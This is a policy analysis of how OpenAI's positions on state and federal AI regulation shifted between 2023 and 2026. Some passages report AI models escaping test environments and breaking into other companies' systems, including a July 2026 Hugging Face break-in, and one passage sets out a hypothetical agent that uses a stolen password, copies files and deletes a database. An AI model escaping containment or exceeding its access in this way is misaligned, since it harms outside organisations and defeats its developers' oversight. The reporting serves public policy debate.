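Lehane explained the change of tone that week in an Axios interview, *Chris Lehane on OpenAI's policy strategy for new Trump era*. He said there had been "a pretty significant vibe shift" as people learned more about AI, and that the biggest risk might be missing the opportunity. He also said companies like OpenAI had become fairly comfortable with how they were deploying the technology. He thought state lawmakers were treating AI like social media when it was closer to electricity.

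He also said OpenAI's work was "intersecting with where the administration is going". That alignment was probably at least as important as the company's growing confidence. The administration had just revoked its predecessor's order, so binding federal rules had little chance, but a proposal about growth, China and fewer state laws fitted its priorities.

### Altman returns to the Senate

On May 8, 2025, Altman told the Senate Commerce Committee that staying ahead would take "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". Fortune (2025), which reported these remarks, called the testimony "worlds away" from his first appearance, in 2023. Altman also said the United States needed to keep doing what had worked and "not make a silly mistake".

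Ted Cruz, the committee's Republican chairman, asked Altman about a European-style system in which the government would have to approve AI models before release. Altman said it would be "disastrous".

This statement contradicts the 2023 testimony more directly than any other from these years. A license to release a model is a form of government approval before release, and Altman had suggested such licenses to the same chamber in 2023. Cruz had asked about a heavy-handed process, and a narrow license for a few extremely capable models might be different, but Altman did not draw that distinction for the committee. American models had also become much more capable since he last recommended licensing, which by his 2023 reasoning should have strengthened the case for it.

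Cruz's comparison was also inaccurate, since the AI Act does not make developers of general-purpose models wait for official approval. So Altman was rejecting something stricter than the European rules that would apply to OpenAI's models. A few months later, the company agreed to sign the EU code of practice.

### The ten-year moratorium

Later that month the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws. Supporters wanted to prevent a patchwork of state rules. Opponents, including some Republicans, objected that it would block state protections while Congress put nothing in their place. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

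The moratorium would have given OpenAI the relief it had asked for in March and more, since it also covered many state laws unrelated to frontier models. Altman's case to the Commerce Committee had been close to that of the moratorium's supporters. He said OpenAI would find it very hard to comply with 50 different sets of rules, and that he wanted a single, light federal framework.

It is less clear whether OpenAI wanted this particular ban. Its own plan tied relief from state law to participation in a federal program, however loose. The moratorium had no such condition, so a company could have refused every federal request to test its models and still been free of state rules for ten years. OpenAI's March submission is good evidence that it favored preemption, but weak evidence that it favored unconditional preemption.

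The vote left states free to keep legislating, and two were close to passing frontier safety laws. New York's legislature had approved the RAISE Act in June, and Wiener was working on SB 53 in California.

### The letter to Governor Newsom

On August 11, six weeks after the Senate vote, OpenAI proposed another way to reduce its obligations under state law. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) asked California Governor Newsom to treat frontier developers as complying with the state's requirements if they either signed a parallel set of rules, such as the EU code of practice, or made a safety agreement with a federal agency, such as CAISI.

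OpenAI had already done the latter and had announced the week before that it would do the former. Under this proposal, it would have met California's requirements without changing anything.

A company could also sign either agreement and then break it. OpenAI's arrangement with CAISI was voluntary, and CAISI could not punish a company that ignored its findings. The EU code was more enforceable, but European officials would have decided whether to enforce it, and California could have done nothing if they chose not to. The code also did not require everything that SB 53 did. Companies that signed it had to write safety frameworks and reports on their models but did not have to publish them in full, according to *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* in Transformer. Californians would have lost much of the transparency that was the bill's main purpose.

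One of Lehane's reasons for the proposal was that federal and European bodies could carry out tests that a state "simply cannot do", because the work requires sensitive information and national security expertise. This is true, but SB 53 left testing to developers, and required them to explain how they tested their models and to follow the procedures they published. California needed enough expertise to understand those documents and recognize when a developer had not followed them, which is much less than it would need to test models itself.

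He also asked California to exempt small developers and warned against creating an AI version of the California Environmental Quality Act, a state law that critics blame for slow, expensive construction. The worry about small firms was reasonable in general but had little to do with the bill, because its main duties already applied only to companies with more than $100 million in annual revenue. Legislators later raised that threshold to $500 million.

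Lehane also wrote that Chinese companies were unlikely to obey American state laws and would gain from inconsistent standards that burdened their competitors. He asked Newsom to imagine the Space Race if regulations had held back California's aerospace industry. When OpenAI (2025) published the letter the next day, it repeated the comparison and said 1,000 AI bills were moving through state legislatures. It presented the choice as between clear national standards and a patchwork that could slow innovation without improving safety.

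Critics doubted that OpenAI wanted national standards at all. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, called the company's position "very disingenuous" because it had never set out coherent principles for federal regulation, Transformer reported. He suspected that its real aim was to "make the number of bills go down". *The Safe Harbor Trap*, by the pseudonymous writer nomadsvagabonds, called the request regulatory arbitrage, an attempt to choose the most convenient set of rules.

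Brundage was a little unfair about 2023, when Altman had sketched a federal licensing system, but he was largely right about 2025. OpenAI's most detailed federal proposal that year was its March submission, which proposed only voluntary measures. If OpenAI had wanted one strong national rule in place of 50 weak ones, it could have published a draft, but it published nothing close to one until June 2026.

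### Did OpenAI oppose SB 53?

Later accounts of OpenAI's position on SB 53 conflict. In August 2026 The Next Web described it as a law that OpenAI had "once fought", and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) wrote in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that the company had lobbied against the bill. In the statement that both articles covered, OpenAI presented its public support for the law as part of an effort to raise safety standards across the industry.

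OpenAI probably did not campaign openly for or against SB 53. The best evidence is the official analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), which legislators received on September 11, 2025, shortly before the final votes. It lists every organization that had registered a position. Anthropic is among the supporters, but OpenAI is listed as neither a supporter nor an opponent. The committee cautioned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after recent amendments, but a company that had campaigned openly would probably still be listed.

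Several trade associations registered opposition to SB 53, including the Chamber of Progress and the Consumer Technology Association. Others, including TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. These groups did not necessarily speak for OpenAI. TechNet and its allies complained that the bill focused on large developers and overlooked small ones that might build dangerous models, such as DeepSeek, but OpenAI's Lehane had asked Newsom to spare small developers.

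OpenAI's letter never mentions SB 53 by name, but SB 53 was the main California bill on frontier safety at the time, and the proposal made sense only as a response to requirements of that kind. Industry Insider — California and Transformer both read the letter fairly, the first as a warning that the bill would create duplicative and burdensome requirements and the second as a request for a free pass.

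OpenAI did not formally oppose SB 53 as it had SB 1047, but it lobbied to make the law largely irrelevant to itself. It is reasonable to say that OpenAI "lobbied against" the bill, but "fought" suggests a more open campaign than the evidence supports. OpenAI's statements of support are accurate only for the period after the bill became law. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 while legislators were still deciding. OpenAI did not, though an endorsement from a second leading laboratory might have helped.

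This account may be missing private lobbying. Transformer reported that technology companies were making most of their complaints about the bill in Wiener's office rather than in public, but it did not name the companies. Some of the lobbying evidently worked, since the committee's analysis says that legislators narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. They removed a requirement for independent audits that would have begun in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, dropped contractors from the whistleblower protections, and made companies' assessments of risks from internal use confidential. Nobody has shown how many of these changes, if any, resulted from OpenAI's lobbying.

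When Newsom signed the bill on September 29, OpenAI praised the state for opening "a critical path toward harmonization" with federal policy, in a statement quoted by Tech Policy Press. A spokesperson called harmonization the most effective approach to AI safety and added the condition "if implemented correctly", according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

OpenAI seems to have been praising the clause that lets California accept an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting, the only part of the law that resembled its proposal. The state had rejected the rest of the proposal. Even this clause offered much less than Lehane had requested, because a voluntary agreement with CAISI would not qualify.

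### Late 2025

OpenAI still preferred national rules after the new law. That autumn, Lehane argued that the United States leads best with clear national standards, as it had with railroads, aviation and the internet. Republicans in Washington made two more attempts to restrain the states. In November, Republican leaders in Congress looked for a way to add preemption of state AI laws to the annual defense bill, but they gave up in early December for lack of support. Trump then signed his executive order against state AI laws later that month.

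OpenAI's role in these attempts is uncertain. The company had wanted preemption since at least March, and Leading the Future, a super PAC that Brockman helps fund, was campaigning for a single national standard. But Brockman's donations do not prove what OpenAI lobbied for, and the company could favor preemption without supporting a particular bill or order.

On October 27 OpenAI (2025) sent the White House science office recommendations on building enough energy capacity for AI. It praised the AI Action Plan and welcomed a Department of Energy move to streamline state-by-state processes that had delayed energy projects. OpenAI thought differences between states were holding the industry back on electricity as well as safety.

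Neither late-2025 attempt matched the trade OpenAI had proposed in March. The executive order left SB 53 in place, and Congress had still not decided what federal rules, voluntary or binding, should replace the state laws the administration wanted to remove.

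## How did its position move during 2026?

OpenAI's January advice to politicians barely touched on frontier models. On January 19, Lehane offered midterm candidates a six-point AI agenda in *Special Edition*, an issue of OpenAI's policy newsletter. He said he was sharing it in a personal capacity with candidates who had asked him what to promise. He proposed guaranteeing every American basic access to AI before 2030, a new corporate structure in which the public would own about a third of a company, and heavy investment in energy. Jones (2026), in *OpenAI lays out policy roadmap for US midterm elections*, called the proposals unusually detailed and bold for an AI company.

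The only safety rules on the list were for children. Lehane wanted companies to verify users' ages, limit children's time and bar children from companion chatbots. The ban went further than California's SB 1119, which does not include one. He wanted to put these protections into "a single national overall AI safety standard", but did not say what else it should contain. He also criticized people who wanted to slow AI or restrict it to "elites, experts, and regulators", an approach he associated with Europe.

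By March OpenAI was saying more about extreme risks. In its March 16 newsletter, which Tech Jacks Solutions quoted, it called for "clear national standards" aimed at preventing the most serious harms. It still wanted the federal government to set those standards, and the White House and House Republicans were reportedly preparing a package to preempt state AI laws.

### The Illinois liability bill

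Meanwhile, OpenAI was backing an Illinois bill that would have protected AI companies from lawsuits over catastrophes. State senator Bill Cunningham, a Chicago Democrat, introduced the bill, SB 3444, on February 4, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*. OpenAI seems to have done more than endorse the bill, which Cutinello (2026) described as "an initiative of OpenAI" in *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI*, a report on an April 9 hearing.

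The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* bill dealt with "critical harm", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. A frontier model had to have caused or materially enabled the harm, either through someone creating or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or by doing something, without meaningful human intervention, that would be a crime if a person did it.

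A developer would not be liable for such harm if it met these conditions:

- It had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.
- It had published a safety and security protocol, and had followed it before releasing the model.
- It had published a transparency report when it released the model, summarizing its risk assessments and what it had done about the risks.

If a company's engineers had carelessly overlooked a flaw in its safeguards, and someone had then used the model to make a pathogen that killed thousands of people, the victims' families would have had to show that the company was reckless, not just careless. Recklessness roughly means knowing of a serious risk and disregarding it. The shield also applied only from 100 casualties or $1 billion in damage, so a company could have been easier to sue over a smaller disaster than over a larger one.

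Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, asked two law professors about this standard. Anat Lior of Drexel University said a company's state of mind does not usually matter legally when it engages in highly dangerous activities, and that intent would be very hard to prove in an AI case. Gabriel Weil of Touro University, who has worked with lawmakers on bills to increase AI developers' liability, called the approach "pretty indefensible".

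OpenAI's spokesperson defended SB 3444 as a way to reduce the risk of serious harm while still getting the technology to people and businesses. A shield could in principle do this by rewarding companies that publish their safety procedures. But California's SB 53 had required large developers to publish similar documents since January 1, so the shield would mostly have rewarded them for work they already had to do. A developer that published nothing would have lost the shield but faced no penalty under SB 3444.

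A developer with a similar safety protocol could also qualify more easily, by agreeing to be bound by the European Union's requirements or by making an agreement to give a federal agency access to its models for evaluation. Lehane had asked Newsom to accept almost exactly these alternatives in August 2025, and OpenAI had already taken up both. Compliance with another state's similar rules would also have sufficed. The act would have lapsed entirely once the federal government adopted overlapping requirements.

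SB 3444 therefore combined OpenAI's March 2025 request for liability protection with its August 2025 request for credit for agreements made elsewhere. The main change was that OpenAI now sought that protection from a state.

Anthropic opposed SB 3444 in mid-April, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". It supported SB 3261, which would have required developers to publish safety and child protection plans and made them liable when their models seriously harmed children. Experts told Munis that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass. By then, OpenAI was also describing state laws as useful in their own right. Its spokesperson said the company would keep working with states while there was no federal legislation, and hoped their laws would "inform a national framework".

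### The switch to SB 315

In a May 12 interview at OpenAI's new Washington office, Lehane told Axios that AI companies and the government had become so dependent on each other that managing them might take a new hybrid of public and private institutions. Axios summarized his argument as being that the companies needed government contracts and "light regs", while the government needed AI systems. He also thought bad politics could crush the companies unless they found ways to share the wealth they created, as Alaska shares its oil and gas revenue with residents.

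The next day OpenAI endorsed SB 315, a considerably stricter bill than SB 3444. It announced the decision in its newsletter issue *Intelligence as a Utility*, where it gave two reasons for its support: the bill focused on the most capable models and the most serious harms, and it closely matched the laws in California and New York. In the same issue, the first in which it had endorsed legislation, OpenAI also backed the Kids Online Safety Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress.

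The main concession was the yearly independent audit. OpenAI was now asking Illinois to impose a requirement on it that neither California nor New York had. SB 315 also included legal penalties and preserved people's other legal remedies, some of which SB 3444 would have removed.

The bill passed the Illinois House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to the law firm Akerman. OpenAI probably could not have stopped a bill with that much support, though it might have been able to weaken the audit. Meanwhile, SB 3444 had stalled, and the Senate sent it back to the Assignments committee on May 22, as the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* page shows. By then OpenAI had dropped its support for SB 3444 after some of its employees objected, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*.

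According to WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill* (2026), Lehane said that OpenAI's blanket support for SB 3444 had been an oversight and that the company had never supported the liability shield.

This is hard to reconcile with the bill, which would have required developers to publish a protocol and a transparency report only as conditions of the shield. Without the shield, SB 3444 would have required almost nothing of developers, except that any certificate they filed with the attorney general be truthful. Lehane may have meant that OpenAI cared mainly about getting credit for its European and federal agreements, which would fit its earlier letter to Newsom. But under SB 3444, those agreements served mainly to qualify a developer for the shield.

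### Reverse federalism

OpenAI's endorsement of SB 315 was part of reverse federalism, the plan that Lehane explained in an interview Politico published on May 20. It is meant to work in stages:

1. A few large states pass frontier safety laws that closely resemble one another.
2. Developers follow those laws across the country, which makes them a national standard in practice.
3. Congress turns the shared rules into federal law and adds what only the federal government can provide, such as testing that uses classified information.
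4. The federal law then preempts state laws on the same risks.

In 2025, OpenAI wanted the federal government to remove state obligations in return for voluntary cooperation, then asked California to accept agreements made elsewhere in place of its own requirements. Under reverse federalism, OpenAI accepted that states would impose duties on it, tried to make those duties consistent across states, and moved federal preemption from the first step of its plan to the last.

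Lehane said OpenAI was working with the states because California, New York and Illinois were always going to regulate AI, so the only question was "what kind" of regulation they would choose. He also said the strategy would create the standards OpenAI had "originally called for at the federal level". That fairly describes the company's wish for uniform rules, but it is misleading about their content, because OpenAI's federal proposal of March 2025 was voluntary and the state laws are mandatory.

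He modeled the plan on data privacy. Technology lobbyists had persuaded many states to pass nearly identical privacy laws while Congress debated a federal one. Privacy advocates widely regarded those laws as gifts to the industry, particularly because they did not let people sue over violations. Congress never passed the federal privacy law. If the same happened with AI, OpenAI would have fairly uniform state rules, and the country would have no mandatory federal testing.

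Safety advocates had some reason for suspicion. Politico reported that the California and New York laws largely reflected OpenAI's preferences and followed substantial input from its lobbyists. This supports the view that the company lobbied privately on SB 53, though the article does not identify which provisions the lobbyists changed. It described the laws as weak and creating little new liability. But Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a safety group that had clashed with OpenAI over state legislation, told Politico he was pleasantly surprised that the company had endorsed mandatory audits in Illinois.

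### The June policy agenda

OpenAI set out the federal half of the plan in early June. On June 1 it published *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), which distanced the company from outside political groups. The Blueprint followed on June 2 and a general policy agenda on June 3. That same week, according to Khan, the White House issued an executive order on advanced AI, Altman met congressional leaders, and Representatives Obernolte and Trahan circulated a bipartisan draft bill.

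The agenda ranges from schools to electricity prices, but it begins with frontier safety. OpenAI wrote that it supported state efforts to align around SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, including "enforceable accountability" for developers that failed to meet their responsibilities. It then asked Congress for a comprehensive federal framework under which CAISI would evaluate the most capable models, create a system of independent assessors, and monitor progress toward recursive self-improvement.

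OpenAI's request for mandatory evaluations is its clearest break with 2025, when it wanted federal testing to be voluntary. It still opposed letting CAISI block a release.

OpenAI addressed preemption in one sentence, saying that with "a comprehensive federal framework in place", it would support preempting state laws that regulated "the same frontier safety risks". A federal law that removed state rules without replacing them would not meet this condition. The ten-year moratorium that the House passed in 2025 would not have met it, and neither would the voluntary program OpenAI itself had proposed.

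OpenAI did not define "comprehensive" in the agenda, but the Blueprint treats the three state laws as a foundation for federal legislation and "not its endpoint", which implies that Congress should at least match them. States would keep control of other subjects, including protections for young people and environmental policy. But they could not set stricter frontier safety rules than the federal law, even if Congress copied the existing state rules and never updated them.

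In the agenda, OpenAI listed incident reporting only among "more ambitious ideas" that policymakers should begin considering, alongside plans for containing models and new international bodies. This is odd because the state laws it praised on the same page already require developers to report serious incidents, and the Blueprint included reporting among its minimum requirements. OpenAI may have meant a broader kind of reporting, but it did not explain the difference.

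OpenAI also reversed its position on liability. In the Blueprint, it opposed "blanket safe harbors" less than seven weeks after its spokesperson had defended SB 3444. The Blueprint also says the world "needs more than voluntary commitments", nearly the same words Lehane used in September. The company's public acceptance of binding federal rules is therefore best dated to June.

### The limits OpenAI set in July

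At the start of July, Altman proposed a US-led international forum. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the forum would set standards, whereas Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted more prescriptive rules like those of the Federal Aviation Administration. OpenAI had also agreed to release its GPT-5.6 models first to government-approved partners. This gave officials some influence over who received the models, but only by agreement and only for the initial release.

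After Governor Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, Lehane published a post on July 15 naming three core elements he wanted other states to copy: a safety framework with published risk assessments, reporting of serious incidents, and independent audits. Audits, which had been an addition in one state, were now part of OpenAI's preferred template, and the California and New York laws did not fully match it.

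Most of the post's warnings were about states doing too much. Lehane accepted that legislators often add provisions to win votes, but asked for "discipline" to avoid "policy creep". He did not want states to manage major national security risks or carry out highly technical reviews of models. He dismissed a "performative or virtue signaling approach" that would produce chaos at the state level. He wanted whistleblower protections in federal law but left them off his list of core state elements.

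He was more flexible about Congress, writing that no draft with a realistic chance of passing would be perfect. He wanted federal testing to prevent harm, so that the country would not have to rely mainly on holding companies accountable afterward. Meanwhile, the administration was developing a framework for testing models' hacking abilities and hoped to finish it by early August. Lehane supported this work. He said it was understandable that testing had begun before the framework was complete, but that the experience had shown the need for a consistent, repeatable process.

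### The August request to California

On August 21, OpenAI asked California to make SB 53 stricter. It was the first major AI developer to call for changes to the law, according to The Next Web. The request followed a July incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

OpenAI's global affairs team asked California for two changes in a LinkedIn post, which Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes. Developers would have to monitor frontier models "under training or evaluation" for conduct that could bypass another organization's security controls and compromise its confidential information. They would also need stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development to stop the model from getting around their own controls.

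Both changes would extend SB 53 to cover dangers it handles poorly. As Quiroz-Gutierrez explained, the law already required large developers to describe how they protect their models from theft or tampering. OpenAI's cybersecurity request also covered the risk that a model itself might break into computer systems. The monitoring duty would begin during a model's training, long before the public release that triggers a transparency report.

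The monitoring request was still narrow. It concerned outside organizations' confidential information, so a model that damaged another company's systems without exposing any secrets might not have counted. The passages that Engadget quoted would have required developers to monitor their models, but not to tell anyone what they found. On September 9, Lehane wrote that OpenAI had "advocated in California" for prompt written notice to affected parties. The company may have done so in private or elsewhere in the post Engadget quoted. Lehane's September version was broader because it covered models that altered or destroyed protected systems, but narrower because it applied only after a successful break-in.

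Quick action was unlikely because the legislature's session ended on August 31. OpenAI had been praising SB 53 since Newsom signed it, but Engadget called the request a "surprising 180" and said OpenAI had opposed the bill in 2024, apparently confusing it with SB 1047. The more notable change was from OpenAI's July post, which warned states against adding to the common template. Five weeks later, OpenAI was asking California to add something that neither New York nor Illinois required.

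### Early September

OpenAI kept investing in the state campaign. On September 5, Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (2026) reported that the company had hired three specialists in state policy. Jessica Schumer, who had led Amazon's public policy work in New York, would cover the Northeast. Caulder Harvill-Childs, a Republican who had worked for Meta, would cover the Southeast. Thomas MacLellan would handle state policy on cyber defense.

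Four days later, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national rules and endorsed the four California bills. Lehane still wanted states to converge on common safeguards, but added that "harmonization does not mean freezing requirements in place". Although OpenAI had previously asked states to stay within a template, he now encouraged them to "raise the bar" until Congress acted.

### Before and after the July break-in

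The Next Web dates the Hugging Face break-in to late July, which puts it between Lehane's July 15 post and the request to California.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's step | What it newly accepted | What it still resisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before the break-in** | | | |
| January 19 | Lehane's advice to candidates | National child safety rules, including age checks | Tight control of AI by regulators |
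| By April | Support for SB 3444 | Published safety protocols as the price of a liability shield | Liability for catastrophes caused by carelessness |
| May 13 | Endorsement of SB 315 | Mandatory yearly audits | State laws that differ widely |
| June 2–3 | Blueprint and policy agenda | Required CAISI testing; no blanket liability shield | A federal veto on releases; separate state rules once a federal framework exists |
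| July 15 | Post on state and federal action | Audits as a core part of state laws | Technical reviews by states |
| **After the break-in** | | | |
| August 21 | Request to strengthen SB 53 | Required monitoring of models in training and testing | No new objection |
| September 9 | Request to Congress | Required notice to victims of break-ins; stricter state rules until Congress acts | A federal veto on releases |

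## How much of the position really changed?

Euronews called OpenAI's request a "U-turn" in the headline of Roselyne Min's September 11 article. The summary below it said the request came a week after the release of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had delayed over cybersecurity concerns. Euronews' *OpenAI vollzieht Kehrtwende* (2026) also used the German word for a U-turn, while its *OpenAI change de cap et demande des règles nationales contraignantes sur l'IA* (2026) used the milder "changes course". Shah, covering the same post for Reuters, called it "a major push" for binding rules.

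DW had already used the term "U-turn" in May 2023, when Altman dropped his threat to leave Europe two days after making it. That reversal was about staying in a market, whereas the 2026 change was about what the law should require. How large the 2026 change looks depends on the starting point. The obvious starting point is March 2025, when OpenAI offered the White House voluntary cooperation in return for relief from state rules.

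| | March 2025 | June 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding or voluntary | Voluntary | Binding, with penalties left open | Binding, with penalties left open |
| Federal or state | A federal program in place of state rules | Similar state laws, then a federal law built on them | A federal law; stricter state laws until it passes |
| Preemption | For companies that joined the program | Once a comprehensive federal framework is in place | Not mentioned; the June terms still stand |
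| Outside assessment | Optional government testing | Yearly audits, periodic technical assessments, and a CAISI evaluation before release that cannot block it | As in June |
| Incident reporting | No duty | Critical incidents involving deployed models | Adds notice to organizations that a model breaks into during development or testing; other incidents undefined |
| Who is covered | Companies that chose to join | Developers of the most capable models | "The handful of well-resourced laboratories" at the frontier |
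| Slowing development | Not part of the offer | CAISI informs governments' decisions about pace | Shared standards for when to slow or stop, with no agency to enforce them |

Most of the change in OpenAI's position came between March 2025 and June 2026. Euronews described the direction of the shift correctly but placed it about three months too late, since OpenAI had already asked for mandatory federal testing in June. OpenAI's September post changed the position much less, mainly on incidents and on slowing down.

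OpenAI's position on slowing AI development was still unsettled. In June the Blueprint said that no single lab or company should decide the pace of AI innovation, and it assigned CAISI to inform those who would. In August Lehane told the Guardian that a national law should include a pause mechanism, and he expected such a law in early 2027, when a new Congress arrives, according to The Next Web. On September 9 he wanted Congress to act sooner, before it adjourned, but he no longer mentioned a pause mechanism.

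OpenAI clearly accepted binding procedures, but it is much less clear that it accepted a binding limit on risk. Under the Blueprint, companies would have to test their models, publish the results and hire auditors, and a regulator could fairly easily tell whether they had done so. They would also have to "implement appropriate safeguards". But Zvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* quotes a post pointing out that OpenAI left unclear what should happen if tests suggest a model is too dangerous to deploy. A court might decide that releasing such a model broke the safeguards duty, or that the developer had met the duty by explaining why it thought the risk was acceptable.

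### A break-in during a test

Suppose a large developer is testing an unreleased AI agent on hacking exercises. The agent gets out of its test environment and uses a stolen password to enter the servers of a billing software company, where it copies confidential customer files and deletes a database. Repairs cost $4 million, nobody is hurt, and the developer's staff notice the breach two days later. The software company might be able to sue under ordinary law. The four versions below differ in what AI-specific rules would require of the developer.

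Under the March 2025 proposal, the developer would not have been required to do anything. If it had joined the voluntary federal program, it would have agreed to share information about its models' risks with the Commerce Department, and it might have mentioned the break-in. In return, it would have gained protection from state rules on frontier model security, so a state would have had trouble making up for the lack of a federal requirement.

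Under SB 53 as signed, the developer would probably still have owed no report, because nobody was hurt and the damage fell far short of the law's definition of a catastrophe. Even if the agent had deceived its developer in a way that made the incident reportable, the report would have gone to the state, not to the software company. The developer could still have faced a penalty if it had broken its own published framework, for example by skipping an isolation measure it had promised there.

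OpenAI also disclosed the July break-in at Hugging Face, even though California's disclosure rules didn't cover it, according to The Next Web, which cites Politico.

Under SB 53 as OpenAI asked to amend it, the developer's duties would have begun before the break-in. The developer would have had to monitor the agent during the test for conduct that could bypass another organization's security and compromise its confidential information, and it would have needed stronger defenses to stop the agent from getting out. It would have owed both duties to the state, and the attorney general might have argued that a two-day delay in noticing the break-in showed inadequate monitoring.

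The wording Engadget quotes would not have required the developer to notify the software company unless lawmakers had added the written notice requirement that Lehane later said OpenAI had advocated.

Under the September 2026 request, the developer would have to notify the software company promptly in writing, because the agent got past the company's security controls without authorization, copied confidential files and destroyed data. The developer would also have to monitor for misaligned behavior and show that its safeguards worked, though Lehane does not say to whom.

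It might not have to tell the federal government, because the agent was unreleased and the Blueprint's reporting rule covers deployed models. Unless Congress extended that rule to break-ins during tests, the government might not learn what had happened, even though the software company would.

This is a large improvement for the victim, since a company that knows about a break-in can change its passwords and warn its customers. It does less for public safety, because each victim sees only its own case. The Next Web reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI, and a regulator that received reports from every developer could look for a common cause.

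### The case that it was a reversal

OpenAI wanted federal testing to be optional in March 2025 and mandatory fifteen months later. The change matters most for a developer that does not want to cooperate. Under the 2025 proposal, it could have stayed out of the program, though it would have lost protection from state rules. The 2026 proposal would make staying out illegal.

OpenAI's position on liability changed just as much. It sought protection in 2025 and early 2026, but by June it rejected blanket safe harbors.

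Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, wrote in the Guardian that some of the companies now asking for regulation had been pushing to overturn most state AI laws less than a year earlier. "You can't complain about an irresponsible AI race while fighting commonsense guardrails," he added, in a passage quoted by The Next Web. The timing he describes fits the industry's campaign for preemption in late 2025, though OpenAI's part in that campaign is uncertain.

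Lehane writes that OpenAI had reconsidered some of the California bills it endorsed in September. OpenAI also lists "adaptability" among the five principles in its June agenda, meaning it is prepared to update its positions as it learns more. But Lehane doesn't acknowledge the larger change, from voluntary to mandatory federal testing. He also lists SB 53 among the laws OpenAI has supported. The Next Web reported that Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, who followed the company's dealings with the bill before it passed, called a similar line in the August statement "a little funny".

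OpenAI still holds to one important part of its earlier position, Altman's 2025 objection to requiring government approval before release. Under the rules it now seeks, a developer would have to submit its model to CAISI but would not need permission to release it.

### The case that it was not

In 2023, Altman suggested that the federal government license the most powerful models, so the idea of binding federal rules for a few companies was already familiar at OpenAI. It looks as if the voluntary proposal of 2025 was the exception and the company returned in 2026 to roughly its 2023 position.

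OpenAI has changed direction twice, from supporting binding rules to supporting voluntary ones and then back to binding ones. The second change only partly restored its 2023 position, since CAISI would have no veto. The 2023 testimony rules out the simpler account that OpenAI had always opposed regulation and gave in during 2026.

OpenAI's preference for federal rules has been more consistent since 2023. In July 2026, after Illinois had passed its law, Lehane still wrote that the country "would be best served by a national framework".

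This preference concerns which government should make the rules, though, not how strict they should be. While Congress was not close to passing a binding proposal, a company could call for federal rules without facing any. A better test is which state rules OpenAI would accept in the meantime. It went from opposing SB 1047 in 2024 to supporting mandatory audits in Illinois in 2026, so by that test its position changed a good deal.

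In *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, an article for The Next Web, Stan (2026) argues that OpenAI's position did not reverse. OpenAI was promoting state laws and asking Congress for mandatory rules, while its president helped fund a super PAC that wanted federal law to override the states. Stan considers these positions consistent because each serves OpenAI's aim of influencing how the rules are written: "The constant is not the venue, it is who holds the pen." On this reading, OpenAI chooses whichever venue gives it the best chance of shaping the text.

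Decent evidence supports this. Politico's May article, which Encode (2026) reproduces, described OpenAI as lobbying for state safety laws "that the industry can live with". Khan notes that the company published its Blueprint, a full federal framework, when Washington was searching for one. OpenAI has also been selective about states. The Next Web, covering Lehane's September post, concluded that the company's principle was "which state rules, not whether". In the same week as the post, Florida's attorney general proposed criminal sanctions for AI companies, including a power to suspend a company from operating in the state. OpenAI had said nothing about that plan when The Next Web's article appeared.

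The Florida example is weak, since the proposal was only days old. The super PAC is also a poor guide to what OpenAI wants, because the money is Brockman's, not the company's, as The Next Web acknowledges. But the general point holds up well, and it explains how OpenAI could warn states about "mission creep" in July and ask California for a stricter law in August. The company objected to provisions outside its preferred template, not to state regulation as such, and the August request was for provisions of its own choosing.

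Calvin made a related point about the name "reverse federalism", writing that it "seems kinda like normal federalism to me". States have often passed laws first, with Congress following later. A company working to keep the state laws alike, so that Congress has only one model to copy, is less usual.

Stan's argument is much less successful at explaining why the rules became stricter. OpenAI designed both the voluntary program of March 2025 and the mandatory one of June 2026, so a constant wish to write the rules cannot account for the difference.

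OpenAI has also endorsed some measures it could no longer influence, including the four California bills that had already passed the legislature. Lehane promises to support serious proposals "even when they are not exactly what we would have designed". A federal bill containing something OpenAI has consistently resisted, such as a CAISI veto, would test that promise.

### Does OpenAI still want preemption?

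OpenAI still wants Congress to override state laws, but on narrower terms than in 2025. It still supports the Blueprint's terms, under which the override would apply to state laws on "the same frontier safety risks" once a comprehensive federal framework was in place.

The Blueprint also lists what that framework should add to the state laws, including a formal role for CAISI and stronger federal evaluation. On a strict reading of the Blueprint, a bill that only copied SB 53 and barred the states from going further would not be enough.

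But OpenAI does not say when a framework counts as "in place". If preemption began when the president signed the law, states would lose their powers immediately, but mandatory CAISI evaluations could not start until the office was ready, which might take years. Congress could avoid this gap by keeping state laws in force until CAISI was ready. OpenAI has neither proposed nor ruled out that arrangement.

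The scope is just as uncertain. Bloomberg Government warned in 2025 that drafting legislation to preempt state AI laws was harder than deciding to preempt them, and the phrase "the same frontier safety risks" shows why. California's new child safety law would presumably survive, because OpenAI leaves youth protection to the states. It is less clear whether the registry of AI auditors would survive, since it could overlap with CAISI's certification of assessors. The law on genetic material is also a difficult case, because it deals with a frontier risk, biological weapons, but regulates companies that don't develop AI models.

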